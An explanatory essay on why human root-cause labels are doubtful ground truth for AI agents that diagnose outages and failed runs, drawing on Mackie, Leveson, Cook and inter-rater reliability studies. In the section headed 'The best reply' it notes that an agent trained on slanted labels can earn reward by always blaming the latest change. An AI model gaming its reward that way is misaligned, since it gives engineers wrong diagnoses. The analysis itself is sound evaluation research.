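# Human root-cause labels as ground truth for AI agents that diagnose failures

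## What a root-cause label is, and why safety science distrusts it

Root-cause analysis means working backwards from a failure to whatever produced it, to prevent it from happening again. Airlines, hospitals, chemical plants and software companies do it. Usually a person or a small team gathers the records, talks to the people involved and writes a report that includes a sentence, or a box on a form, headed "root cause".

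AI systems called *diagnostic agents* now do some of this work. They examine the records of a failure and report what caused it. The failure might be an outage in a cloud service, such as a shopping site that stops taking orders, or a failed run of another AI agent, such as one that booked the wrong flight. To diagnose an outage, the agent typically starts from an alert and searches the logs (time-stamped messages that programs write as they run), the metrics (measurements such as error rates, minute by minute) and the history of recent changes. It forms a guess, looks for records that would support or contradict it, and then reports which component failed, when and why.

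To check whether an AI agent's diagnosis is right, developers often compare it with a *root-cause label*, the recorded answer to the question "what caused this failure?" The label may be a sentence from an engineer's write-up or a structured entry with a component, a time and a reason. For a failed AI run, it may be the name of one agent and the number of one step. The label serves as *ground truth*, meaning the answer that the test treats as correct, even if it is wrong.

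A root-cause label may well be wrong. People wrote many of these labels, and accident researchers have argued for decades that a person's choice of root cause depends on much besides the accident. If they are right, a diagnostic agent scored against the labels can lose points for a correct answer and gain them for copying the labelers' habits.

How much that matters depends on how developers use the label. The simplest use is exact-match scoring, in which a program compares the agent's answer with the label field by field and gives credit only where they match. This takes little effort and gives the same result every time, but it gives no credit for a true answer that differs from the label.

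Prose answers rarely match word for word, so some developers use an *LLM judge*, a language model that checks whether the agent's answer means the same thing as the label. A judge can match "DB connections exhausted" to "the database ran out of connections". But if it is given only the label to compare against, it can't detect that the label is wrong, or that the agent has named a different cause that was just as real.

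Developers also use labels to train agents. They can use a label as a target, adjusting the model to make it more likely to produce the labelled answer from the same records. They can also use it to set a reward. The model attempts a diagnosis many times, a program or a judge scores each attempt against the label, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A doubtful label in a test affects only one score, but an agent trained on consistently slanted labels learns the slant and applies it to failures that nobody has labelled.

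### One outage with four causes

An invented outage illustrates the difficulty. An online shop runs on one main database, which an engineer capped years ago at 200 simultaneous connections, a generous limit at the time. A developer changes the shop's cache, the layer of fast memory that answers repeated queries in place of the database. The change doubles the load on the database, raising the mid-morning peak from 120 connections to 240. An alert should warn the on-call engineer at 150 connections, early enough to undo the change, but somebody silenced it last month because the nightly backups kept setting it off. At 200 connections the database starts refusing new ones. A failover script should then move the traffic to a standby database with a much higher limit, but nobody ever tested the script, and it crashes, leaving the shop down for two hours.

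The shop would have stayed up if any one of these had been absent. The old cache would have kept the number of connections at 120, which is under the limit. A limit of 500 would have allowed all 240 connections. If the alert had been on, the engineer would have undone the change in time. If the script had worked, the standby database would have taken over.

Lawyers call this check the *but-for test*: would the harm have happened but for the thing in question? The cache change passes it, and so do the low connection limit, the silenced alert and the untested failover script. Of the sixteen possible combinations of these four factors, only the one with all four present brings the shop down, so removing any one of them would have prevented the outage. All four play the same logical role, so any reason for calling one of them the root cause has to come from somewhere other than the logic of the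 outage.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie described factors like these in 1965, using the example of a house fire that experts attributed to a short circuit. The short circuit could not have burned the house down alone; it needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. Those conditions together were enough for a fire, but an arsonist or an overturned stove could also have started one. Mackie called the short circuit an *INUS condition*: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The cache change fits this definition. It is insufficient because it does nothing alone, and it is a necessary part because the other three factors do nothing without it. The four together are sufficient to bring the shop down, but they are unnecessary because a power cut could have done the same without any of them. The other three factors fit the definition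 equally well.

The but-for test counts far too many things as causes. It includes the shoppers, because without them there would have been no load, and the founders, because without them there would have been no shop. It can also miss factors that did contribute. If a power cut had hit the same building in the same minute, the shop would have gone down with or without the cache change, and the test would rule out all four factors. An investigator who wants a short list of causes, let alone a single cause, needs a further, practical criterion.

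Four people could get every fact right, draw the same timeline, and still name four different root causes. An engineer who asks what changed most recently will name the cache change. One who wants the easiest repair will name the connection limit, which takes one line to raise. If the company has a rule against silencing alerts, an auditor will name the silenced alert. The person responsible for surviving the next outage, whatever triggers it, will probably name the failover script.

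*Addressing the Problems of Root Cause Analysis* (Embrey and Henderson, 2004) describes a real incident in which a pharmaceutical company had to throw away a batch, at a cost of nearly a million pounds. The direct cause was that somebody charged the wrong chemical into a vessel. But the plant had recently switched from pallets that held a single chemical to mixed pallets, and nobody had communicated the change properly. It had also introduced a label-scanning system that the operators did not clearly understand, and the independent checks that should have caught the mistake failed. A one-line label could accurately read "operator loaded wrong chemical" or "change to mixed pallets not communicated", and a manager would respond very differently to each.

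### Where an investigation stops

Besides choosing among causes that sit side by side, an investigator has to decide how far back in time to trace them. The developer changed the cache because the site was slow, and the site was slow because marketing had filled it with video. The chain can always be traced further back, and nothing in the events themselves marks where to stop. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen wrote in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that identifying the causes of an accident after the fact depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule" for ending the analysis.

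In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, lists where investigators tend to stop, partly following Rasmussen. Some stop at a familiar kind of event, or a departure from a standard, because it feels like an explanation. Some work backwards and stop at the first event they think somebody could correct. Some run out of information, most often when they reach a person, because it is hard to trace causes "through" a human being. Rasmussen offered this as a practical reason why investigators blame operators so often. In the invented outage, the records would show who silenced the alert and when, but might contain nothing about the backups that kept setting it off. Investigators also stop at causes that are politically acceptable, and leave alone those that would embarrass the organisation or its contractors.

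Leveson uses the 1994 friendly-fire shootdown of a US Army helicopter over the Iraqi no-fly zone to show how the point where an investigation stops can change its verdict. The official report recorded that the helicopter pilots did not switch to the radio frequency required in the zone. An investigator who stops there will conclude that the pilots were partly at fault. According to an independent account, however, the pilots were following orders, since the US commander of the operation had made an exception for helicopters because of a different safety concern. The official chain of events left out that exception.

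Even investigators who agree on the events can disagree about what connects them. In 1995 an American Airlines 757 was approaching Cali, in Colombia. The pilot asked for clearance to take the approach named Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight management computer. In that computer "R" stood for another radio beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes either event. Leveson gives seven explanations of how the request led to the wrong entry:

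- The pilot changed course without checking the effect on the flight path.
- The captain entered the waypoint without the usual check by the other pilot.
- The approach chart and the computer used different identifiers for the same beacon.
- The computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest one.
- The airline had not trained its pilots on duplicate identifiers in South America.
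- The chart manufacturer had not told airlines how its charts and its navigation database differed.
- No worldwide standard existed for such databases.

All seven are plausible, and several could be true at once. Leveson warns that the choice of which one to report can reflect the investigators more than the crash. Two annotators may therefore read the same record with equal care and label it differently, one as "pilot error" and the other as "poor interface design."

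### The case against naming one cause

*How Complex Systems Fail*, by the physician Richard Cook, argues that hospitals, power stations and transport networks have many layers of defence, so a single fault seldom gets through. A catastrophe needs several small failures, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. The invented outage follows this pattern. Cook concludes that "no isolation of the 'root cause' of an accident is possible", and that people who name one anyway are satisfying a social need to attribute the outcome to something specific. He adds that hindsight makes matters worse, because people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how obvious the warning signs were.

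Cook offers almost no data, and he states as a law what may only be a strong tendency. A script that one person runs on one laptop can fail because of one typing error, with no defences against it. His conclusion also overreaches slightly. If every factor was insufficient alone, then nobody can truthfully say that one factor alone caused the failure. Singling one out may still be justified, but the reason has to come from something other than the causal structure.

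His practical objection is harder to answer. He argues that remedies aimed at the last human act before an accident do little to prevent further accidents, because the mixture of hidden faults keeps changing and the identical accident was very unlikely to recur anyway. If the shop responds to its outage by banning cache changes on weekdays, the connection limit, the silenced alert and the broken script will all remain, and a popular sale could also double the load.

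Leveson describes an example from aviation. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor gave way and took the control cables with it. The captain, who had taught himself to fly the aircraft on its engines alone, landed it safely. Investigators at the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board, and engineers at the subcontractor that designed the fuselage, all recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead blamed the incident entirely on the baggage handler who closed the door, and looked for a fix that would stop handlers from forcing it. Yet the incident had shown that the door could look properly shut when it was not, and that the cockpit warning could fail. In March 1974 the cargo door of a fully loaded Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris,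 the floor collapsed in the same way, and 346 people died.

This is one case, chosen by an author with a thesis, so it doesn't show how often a narrow attribution leads to a repeat. It does show how the manufacturer's account could be dangerous without being false. The handler may well have been a but-for cause of the Windsor incident, but so was the design, and only an account that named the design would have led anyone to change it.

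*Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides from Leveson's course on MIT OpenCourseWare, attributes the demand for a single cause to "root cause seduction". Believing that a root cause exists gives people an illusion of control, according to the slides. They then tend to settle on an operator's error or a technical failure and fix that, but the process that produced the symptom continues, so they end up playing "whack a mole". The slides give no evidence for this psychological claim, but most people who have sat through a post-mortem meeting will recognise the relief when somebody finally names a cause.

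The term "root cause" is evidently hard to avoid, since even Leveson uses it. In her chapter, she attacks the official explanations of the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, India, which the government and Union Carbide both blamed on a worker who washed out some pipes. She points out that the investigators could as easily have named the person whose job was to insert a safety disk, or the lack of a second-shift supervisor, a post the company had cut to save money. She adds that the plant had switched off the refrigeration unit, stored the chemical at nearly 20°C when the operating manual allowed at most 5°C, and raised the alarm threshold to match. Yet she also writes that nobody had found the "true root causes" of a similar leak the year before, though by this she means multiple conditions in the organisation.

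Leveson (2026) now sorts the causes of a loss into three levels in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. The bottom level contains the events that directly produce the loss. The middle level contains the conditions behind those events, such as a bad valve design or an operator who did not notice something. The top level contains systemic factors, such as production pressure or poor management of change, which allow the conditions to arise. In the shop example, the database turning connections away belongs at the bottom, and the four factors belong mostly in the middle. The top level would include whatever lets engineers silence an alert with no end date and leave a failover script untested for years. Leveson expects work on the top level to bring the broadest benefit. A diagnostic agent that reads only logs and metrics will find little about systemic factors, and a label with a single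 slot for a component cannot record them.

### Investigators find what their manuals look for

In their 2009 study, *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined the assumptions about accidents in eight investigation manuals. They found that all eight used what they call complex linear models. In these models, an accident is roughly the end point of several chains of cause and effect, in which recent mistakes combine with older, hidden weaknesses. The manuals generally covered factors related to people, technology, organisation and information.

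"What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" concludes that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions of their accident model. It adds a companion principle, "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix": the causes in a report typically become the specific problems that someone sets out to repair. A manual therefore shapes both the findings and the remedies before an accident happens. However, the study examined only documents. It shows what the manuals direct investigators towards, and an experienced investigator can ignore a manual.

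For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), the same team interviewed 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden. They found that many investigations stop at "preventable causes", where somebody can find a remedy that is practical at the moment. This is Rasmussen's stop rule, described by practitioners. In a later Swedish report on the project, *Olycksutredning och sedan* (2012), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues add that investigators chose remedies partly by which causes mattered most and partly by how easily they could think of a concrete proposal. Causes and remedies therefore influence each other, and a "root cause" in an old report may be there because somebody already knew how to fix it.

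Investigators' own beliefs have a similar effect where there is no manual. Embrey and Henderson report on a survey for Britain's Health and Safety Executive that covered 1,500 organisations by telephone and 100 companies in face-to-face interviews. Most investigators thought that accidents come mainly from individuals' failings, and their investigations tended to reflect this belief. Only 18% of the companies used the more structured kinds of investigation, and most did not effectively distinguish immediate causes from underlying ones. Yet the vast majority of respondents felt that their approach had led them to the underlying cause, which suggests that a labeller's confidence is poor evidence that a label is correct.

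A person's job also affects what they see as the root cause. The workers, supervisors and safety experts interviewed for *Root cause analysis of accidents and examining their interrelations* (2025) perceived the root causes of accidents differently. *One event, three investigations* examines what happens when bodies with different public functions investigate the same event. It starts from the premise that causes are "chosen and selected", typically by whoever has the mandate to give the official account.

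### The best reply

Defenders of root-cause labels can reasonably answer most of these criticisms by saying that "root cause" means the cause most worth acting on, not the only cause. The medical review *How to perform a root cause analysis for workup and future prevention of medical errors* describes teams looking for causes in order to identify preventive measures. They look beyond human error to problems in the system, and record contributing factors alongside root causes. A draft NASA procedure that Leveson quotes formally defines the root cause as the first causal action or failure to act, along the chain of events, that policy, practice or individual adherence to procedure could have controlled.

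This position is respectable. It is consistent with Mackie's analysis, because people who hold it accept that several factors were each necessary and then pick one for a stated practical reason. It is also practical for on-call engineers. An engineer whose online shop is down at three in the morning needs to be told to undo the cache change, not given an analysis of production pressure. A diagnostic agent that reliably tells her this is useful.

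Using the label to test an agent creates a problem, because which cause is "most fixable" depends on who is doing the fixing, with what budget, and by when. For the on-call engineer it is the cache change, which she can reverse in a minute, but for the database team, planning the next quarter, it may be the failover script. Labels seldom come with a record of whom they were written for. An agent that sees only the logs therefore has to guess the criterion as well as the cause, and a wrong guess about the criterion is scored as a wrong diagnosis.

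Scoring also weakens the reply, which was convincing because it claimed so little for the label. The person who wrote "cache change" may have meant only that it was the best place to start. But an exact-match program gives "untested failover script" zero, the same score it gives "solar flare", and so will an LLM judge that asks only whether the answer means the same as the label. A defender of the label can't consistently say that it records one useful cause among several and also treat every other answer as an error. Training makes the conflict worse. If the engineers behind the labels usually wrote down the latest change, the easiest way for the agent to earn its reward is to blame the latest change, even when that change was harmless.

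Writing the criterion for choosing a cause into the task could fix much of this. "Name the change that the on-call engineer should undo first" is far more likely to have a single right answer than "name the root cause". But it tests a narrower skill, and a high score would be little evidence that the agent understands why the shop went down.

### Agreement and correctness

The *reliability* of a label is how consistently different people, or one person at different times, give the same label to the same case. Its *validity* is how well it measures what it is meant to measure, which here is what caused the failure. Labels can be highly reliable but quite invalid. If a company tells all its investigators to record the most recent change as the root cause, they will agree almost perfectly, even when that change had nothing to do with the failure.

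The obvious way to measure reliability is to count how often two people agree, but the raw count flatters them. Suppose two investigators each read the same 100 accident files and decide, for every file, whether the operator was to blame. Each of them blames the operator in 70 files, and they give the same answer in 70 files:

| | Second investigator: operator | Second investigator: something else |
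|---|---|---|
| **First investigator: operator** | 55 | 15 |
| **First investigator: something else** | 15 | 15 |

Agreement of 70% sounds fairly good. But two people who never opened the files, and simply blamed the operator at random 70% of the time, would also agree a lot. They would both say "operator" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both say "something else" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, which makes 58% in all. *Kappa*, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

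kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.12 / 0.42 ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so these two investigators are less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa depends on how lopsided the answers are. If each investigator had blamed the operator in only half of the files, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 70% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.4. A percentage of agreement therefore means little unless we also know how often each answer came up.

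The same arithmetic applies to diagnostic agents. If the first investigator's answers are the labels, an agent that replies "operator" to every file without reading any of them matches the label 70% of the time, as often as the second investigator, who read all 100. The two have the same exact-match accuracy but different kappas. The agent's kappa is 0, because constant guessing yields no agreement above chance.

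Kappa does not measure validity, however, and a low value is easy to misread when several causes were each necessary, because two people can then name different causes and both be right. If one engineer labels the shop's outage "cache change" and another labels it "untested failover script", their disagreement lowers kappa. Yet the shop would have stayed up with the old cache, and also with the new cache and a working script. Both engineers have named a real cause, and they disagree about which one to record as the root cause.

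## Accident investigators given the same case

Researchers have tested directly whether investigators agree by giving several of them the same event and comparing their answers. They have used hospital incident reports, military aircraft accidents, a ferry disaster and the records of patients who died. Some concluded that root-cause methods are reliable, while others found agreement little better than chance.

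Differences in the participants' tasks explain much of this contradiction. Some participants had to find the causes in an account of an event, while others were given written causes and only had to sort them into categories. Deciding whether "nobody tested the failover script" is a technical or an organisational cause is far easier than working out from a pile of logs that the script mattered. Agreement needs to be measured separately for each task, because high agreement on sorting is very little evidence that people would agree when finding causes.

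### Two analysts and 300 hospital reports

PRISMA, a root-cause method that Dutch hospitals use, includes both tasks. The analyst writes the event at the top of a page and its direct causes underneath. She then asks why each cause occurred, and keeps asking until she has a tree with the root causes at the bottom. Then she sorts each root cause into one of 20 subcategories, which belong to five main groups: technical, organisational, human, patient-related and other.

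Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues applied the method to 522 events in *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* (2009). In one, the surgeon on duty was in the operating room and had forgotten to pass his beeper to a colleague, which counts as a human cause from outside the department. The analyst ended each tree where objective information ran out and excluded the staff's guesses. This is a stop rule of the kind Rasmussen described, though here the researchers wrote it down.

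Smits, Janssen and colleagues tested the method's reliability in *Analysis of unintended events in hospitals* (2009), using 300 reports from a database of 2,028 events in 30 hospital units. An experienced analyst had already analysed each report, and a different analyst then analysed it again. The researchers compared the root causes the two analysts found in half of the reports, and how they classified root causes in the other half.

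Agreement on sorting was good, with a kappa of 0.71 for the main groups and 0.63 for the full set of subcategories. For the number of root causes in an event, kappa was only 0.46. The emergency-department paper gives nearly the same figures, 0.70 for the main groups and 0.45 for the number of root causes. When the researchers compared the descriptions of the causes, 54% agreed, 17% partly agreed and 29% did not agree. Smits (2009) explains in her doctoral thesis, *Unintended events in hospitals*, that the 29% includes causes for which the other analyst had recorded no counterpart.

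The emergency department events give a rough idea of what a kappa of 0.46 means. Half of them had one root cause, 39% had two, and nearly all the rest had three. If the reports in the reliability study had a similar mix, the two analysts gave the same number of causes in about 68% of them, compared with 41% expected by chance. In roughly one report in three, then, one analyst saw a cause that the other missed, or split into two what the other had written as one.

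The paper concludes from these figures that PRISMA is reliable, and recommends more training in bringing out all the relevant causes. A summary on the US government's patient-safety website says that Smits and colleagues found "only moderate" agreement on the number and type of root causes. The paper's conclusion is fair for sorting causes, but the website's description is closer for finding them, since a test that treated one analyst's causes as ground truth would have marked nearly a third of the descriptions as wrong.

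Even these figures probably overstate the method's reliability a little, because the second analyst worked from reports that somebody else had collected and filled out, so the pair could not differ over whom to interview or what to ask. In the emergency-department study, the researcher interviewed the person who had reported the event but nobody from other departments, and attributed 46% of the root causes to something outside the emergency department. A second investigator who had talked to laboratory staff might have drawn quite a different tree.

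### Sorting works best with broad categories

The most favourable result comes from a study in which people only had to classify causes they were given. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human side of an accident into 19 categories across four levels: what the people at the controls did, the conditions they did it under, how their superiors supervised them, and how the organisation influenced all of this. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) recruited 125 safety professionals from two-day training workshops and had them classify 95 causes from real industrial accidents, first straight after the training and again two weeks later. Ergai and colleagues judged the scheme reliable both between people and over time, with people agreeing slightly more with their own earlier answers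 than with each other.

This is good evidence that trained people can apply the scheme consistently, but the test conditions were favorable. The researchers chose exactly five causes for each of the 19 categories, so every cause had a matching category, whereas investigators also meet causes that fit two categories or none. Two of the paper's authors, Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell, also invented HFACS, so it would be useful to see independent researchers get the same result, though their involvement is no reason to doubt the numbers.

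Agreement falls as the categories get finer. For Snijders, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2009), in *Feasibility and reliability of PRISMA-Medical for specialty-based incident analysis*, safety committees in nine Dutch intensive care units for newborns and children learned PRISMA and applied it to 981 incidents. The researchers also gave the committees test cases, three months and twelve months after the start. The results depended on how fine a distinction the committees had to make:

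| What the committees had to tell apart | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Technical, organisational and human failures | 0.70–0.81 |
| Slips of skill, errors in applying rules, and errors of knowledge | 0.53–0.59 |
| Different kinds of error in applying rules | 0.40–0.47 |

The last row covers choices such as whether a nurse failed to check something or failed to coordinate with a colleague. A hospital would need these distinctions to decide what to change, because the label "human failure", though easy to agree on, is hard to act on.

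Researchers can always raise agreement by asking raters for less detail. In the 300 hospital reports, most disagreements over how to classify causes concerned those from outside the unit, which PRISMA divides into technical, organisational and human causes. Smits and colleagues therefore suggest merging the three into a single "external" category. This would surely raise kappa, but the record would no longer show whether the laboratory had a broken machine, a bad rule or a forgetful employee.

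### 123 aviators and 147 codes

Critics had called HFACS too coarse to point to specific problems, so the US Department of Defense's version adds 147 detailed codes, such as "checklist error" and "overconfidence". O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, tested this version on 123 Navy and Marine Corps aviators who were training as safety officers. Of these, 58 read a summary of a real fixed-wing accident and 65 read one of a real helicopter accident. Each aviator worked alone, for a course grade, and marked the codes that applied. They had no list of causes to work from, so they had to find the causes in the summary and code them in one step.

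O'Connor measured agreement separately for each code, by comparing the spread of the aviators' answers with the spread that random answers would produce:

agreement = 1 − (variance of the answers / variance of random answers)

For a yes-or-no code, random answers have a variance of 0.25. If a share *p* of the aviators chose the code, their answers have a variance of about *p*(1 − *p*), so the result is close to 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*). It is 0 if half the aviators chose the code and 1 if all or none did. O'Connor counted 0.6 or more as substantial agreement, which requires that at least about 89% of the aviators chose the code, or at most about 11%.

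None of the codes that most aviators chose reached the threshold for either accident. The closest was "command oversight inadequate", which 88% chose for the helicopter accident and which scored 0.56. Of the codes that most aviators rejected, 72% reached the threshold for the fixed-wing accident and 88% for the helicopter accident. The aviators therefore agreed much more about what had not caused each accident than about what had.

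Some of the agreement on which codes to reject is easy to reach. O'Connor points out that a reader can reject 35 codes at once if the weather, the technology and the crew's health obviously played no part. An overall percentage of agreement across all 147 codes would have hidden the problem.

The measure also understates agreement on the codes that were chosen. It compares the aviators with someone who tosses a coin for every code and so marks about 73 of them. Compared with a more realistic guesser, who marks a dozen codes, the aviators showed impressive agreement when 71% of them independently picked "checklist error" for the fixed-wing accident. But 71% is still a poor basis for a label, because any two of those aviators picked at random have a 41% chance of disagreeing about whether the checklist was a cause.

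O'Connor also compared the aviators' codes with an answer key, as the developer of a diagnostic agent would. Two psychologists with experience of accident investigation agreed through discussion on 21 codes for the fixed-wing accident and 26 for the helicopter accident. The aviators agreed with the key significantly more than chance on only 6 of the 21 and 9 of the 26. Two of those 6 appear to be errors in the paper, because its counts show that most aviators did not choose them. The aviators disagreed with the key significantly on 8 codes for the fixed-wing accident and 9 for the helicopter accident. For instance, the psychologists thought somebody had ordered a rule violation in the fixed-wing accident, but only 10% of the aviators agreed.

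The study doesn't establish whose codes were right, and it doesn't report how much the two experts disagreed before they talked. Part of the disagreement is only about wording. The official definition of "complacency" mentions "an attitude of overconfidence", and "overconfidence" is a separate code, so two people with the same view of a pilot could choose different codes. O'Connor noticed that aviators who missed one of the experts' codes often chose a similar one. He recommends cutting the number of codes by at least a third.

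A real naval accident also gets a board of at least five people, including a flight surgeon and a maintenance officer, who can examine the wreckage and argue with each other. Aviators working alone from a summary may do worse than a board would, but they resemble the people who label failures for AI benchmarks, who also usually work alone from a written record.

### Agreeing on the links between causes

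Safety scientists who reject the idea of a single root cause have developed methods for mapping many contributing factors. If investigators disagreed only because they had to pick one cause, these methods should eliminate the disagreement.

Holding both the method and the accident constant shows how much of the disagreement comes from the investigators. *Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators* (Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway, 2012) examines individual differences among investigators who independently applied the same technique to the same accident. A later experiment shows in detail which parts of the work people can repeat.

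*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) compares three mapping methods. In Rasmussen's AcciMap, the analyst places each factor at a level of the system, from the equipment up to the government, and draws lines to show which factors influenced which. Leveson's STAMP-CAST treats an accident as a failure of control, so the analyst assigns each factor to a control or feedback channel and says how that channel failed. In the newer AcciNet, the analyst assigns factors to tasks and then classifies them.

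The accident was the March 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors attended a one-day workshop. They learned each method, practised it on the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, and then spent an hour applying it to the Uber crash under exam conditions. Four weeks later they repeated the whole process. The researchers gave them finished lists of 17 to 37 factors, depending on the method, so they did not have to find any causes themselves.

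The table shows hit rates, the share of choices in one analysis that also appeared in another. The study set 0.8 as the acceptable level.

| Task | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Two different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: placing factors at levels | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| AcciMap: drawing links between factors | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| STAMP-CAST: assigning factors to controls | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| STAMP-CAST: classifying the failures | 0.43 | 0.56 |
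| AcciNet: assigning factors to tasks | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet: classifying the factors | 0.56 | 0.44 |

(The left column gives averages for all 30 people. The right column gives medians for 10 of the more experienced ones at the second workshop, which may be why strangers sometimes appear to agree more than people do with themselves.)

None of the tasks reached 0.8, and agreement was by far the lowest on the links. An analyst who returned to the same crash after a month, with the same list of factors, redrew little more than a third of the links, and two different analysts shared about a quarter. This is partly understandable, because 37 factors allow 666 possible pairs and nobody had told the analysts how strong an influence must be to count as a link. But the links are the part of the map that shows what caused what.

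The study recommends STAMP-CAST to people who work alone or in small teams, because its overall agreement between analysts was significantly higher. It scored 0.49, compared with 0.31 for AcciMap and 0.34 for AcciNet, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The comparison with AcciMap is not quite fair. Agreement on placing the factors was almost the same for both methods, and AcciMap fell behind because analysts had to identify links in its second step, whereas in STAMP-CAST's they only had to choose a category. The researchers had also drawn the diagram of controls for the participants, who would presumably have produced different diagrams if they had drawn their own.

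When analysts also have to find the factors, their results depend heavily on the method they use. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes a 2019 study by Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson that used four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. Analysts who used STAMP-CAST overlapped in 65% of the causal factors they identified, and those who used AcciMap in 38%. Between the two methods, the overlap was as low as 8%. Lundberg and colleagues had argued from the text of investigation manuals that investigators find what they look for. The *Sewol* study shows the same effect in finished analyses, although four is a very small sample.

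In a 2022 study by Igene, Johnson and Long, three teams used AcciMap to analyse the same healthcare case and drew 15, 31 and 21 links. The teams were less consistent about factors higher up in the organisation than about those close to the patient, although Leveson expects work on the organisational level to bring the broadest benefit.

### What training achieved

Lack of practice may explain the aviators' poor results. They had two hours of instruction in the coding scheme, while O'Connor cites studies of the original HFACS in which raters reached acceptable agreement after 10 to 16 hours. The safety professionals who sorted 95 causes consistently had attended a two-day workshop.

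But those studies differ in more than hours of training. The well-trained people used about 19 categories instead of 147, and researchers mostly tested them as pairs of specialists, not as a large group of ordinary users. None of these studies gave groups different amounts of training and then tested them on the same cases and codes, so the effect of training is unknown. O'Connor doubts that even extensive training would be enough while the codes overlap. The Uber experiment supports this doubt, since its participants had two rounds of training with feedback and still fell short on every task.

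A reasonable guess is that training helps people apply a clear category in the same way, but helps them much less in agreeing on what belongs on the list.

### Whether anything could have prevented it

Medical reviewers often have to decide whether care harmed the patient and whether anybody could have prevented the harm. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, studied a Dutch university hospital's committee of specialists, which reviews the records of patients who died there. They randomly picked 50 records that the committee had judged some years before and asked it to judge them again without seeing the old verdicts.

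The committee was fairly consistent about whether harm had occurred. It found an adverse event in 25 records the first time and 28 the second, and 22 records were in both groups (kappa 0.64). Kappa for preventability was 0.32, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.65. Of the 23 events that the researchers could compare, the committee changed its mind about 8, and 7 of those changed from preventable to not preventable.

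Agreement also seemed to depend on which specialist studied the record and presented it to the others. Kappa for preventability was 0.64 when the same specialist did so both times and 0.03, about chance level, when a different one did. Judging by the paper's other figures, the groups had only 12 and 11 events, so the gap may be partly luck. (The paper also reports 57% raw agreement for the same-specialist group, which must be an error because kappa can't be higher than raw agreement. The remaining figures imply 10 out of 12.) The evidence on root causes is even weaker. Only nine events had a suspected cause from both rounds, and the kappa of 0.5 had a confidence interval from 0 to 1, which covers everything from chance to perfect agreement.

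Klein and colleagues blame the lack of a clear definition. Their committee called an event preventable if, looking back, it seemed that "certain measures" could have prevented it, but the definition didn't say which measures counted or how much effort and expense they could involve. One doctor may be thinking of a scan that any hospital would have ordered, and another of a specialist at the bedside all night. Reviewers can find evidence of harm in the record, but to judge whether it was preventable they have to decide what would have happened under different care. Annotators who look for the one step that made an AI agent's run fail have to answer the same kind of what-if question.

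Discussion between reviewers may improve agreement only slightly. Klein and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Hofer and others in which pairs of reviewers discussed their cases. Agreement between different pairs was 0.36 before the discussion and 0.40 after it. Two reviewers can come to agree with each other without getting closer to another pair's answer. A label that two experts agreed on after discussion may therefore be less reliable than it sounds, and this applies to O'Connor's answer key too.

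### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor on the left side of the nose had begun to send false readings of the angle at which the air met the aircraft. These readings triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Ethiopia's accident bureau led the investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board took part because the aircraft was American-made, and France's BEA read out the flight recorders.

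The Ethiopian, American and French investigators had the same recordings, years to study them and strong professional reasons to get the cause right, but they published different accounts. The Ethiopian final report, from December 2022, named the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause and described the resulting situation as unrecoverable. The American board agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures and that the report should have said so. The board published its comments itself, complaining that the Ethiopians had left them out. The French agency then published its own comments, which held that the crew's actions and poor coordination had contributed, especially in the first phase of the flight, before MCAS activated.

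The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor failed. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's production, while American investigators thought something had hit the sensor, most likely a bird. At most one of these explanations is right, and better physical evidence could in principle settle the matter.

The argument about the crew is different. It is partly about whether pilots who followed the procedures would have saved the aircraft, and partly about whether the crew's handling belongs in a statement of cause when the software had put the pilots in that situation. Both MCAS and the crew's handling could pass the but-for test.

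National interest could explain the Ethiopian and American positions, since Ethiopia's government owns the airline and Boeing is one of America's largest exporters. It explains the French position less well, because the French sided with the Americans about the crew even though Boeing's rival Airbus has its headquarters in France. Whatever the motives, a benchmark labeled from the Ethiopian report would mark "the crew mishandled the emergency" wrong, while one labeled from the American comments would have to give it at least partial credit.

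## What knowing the outcome does to a judgment of cause

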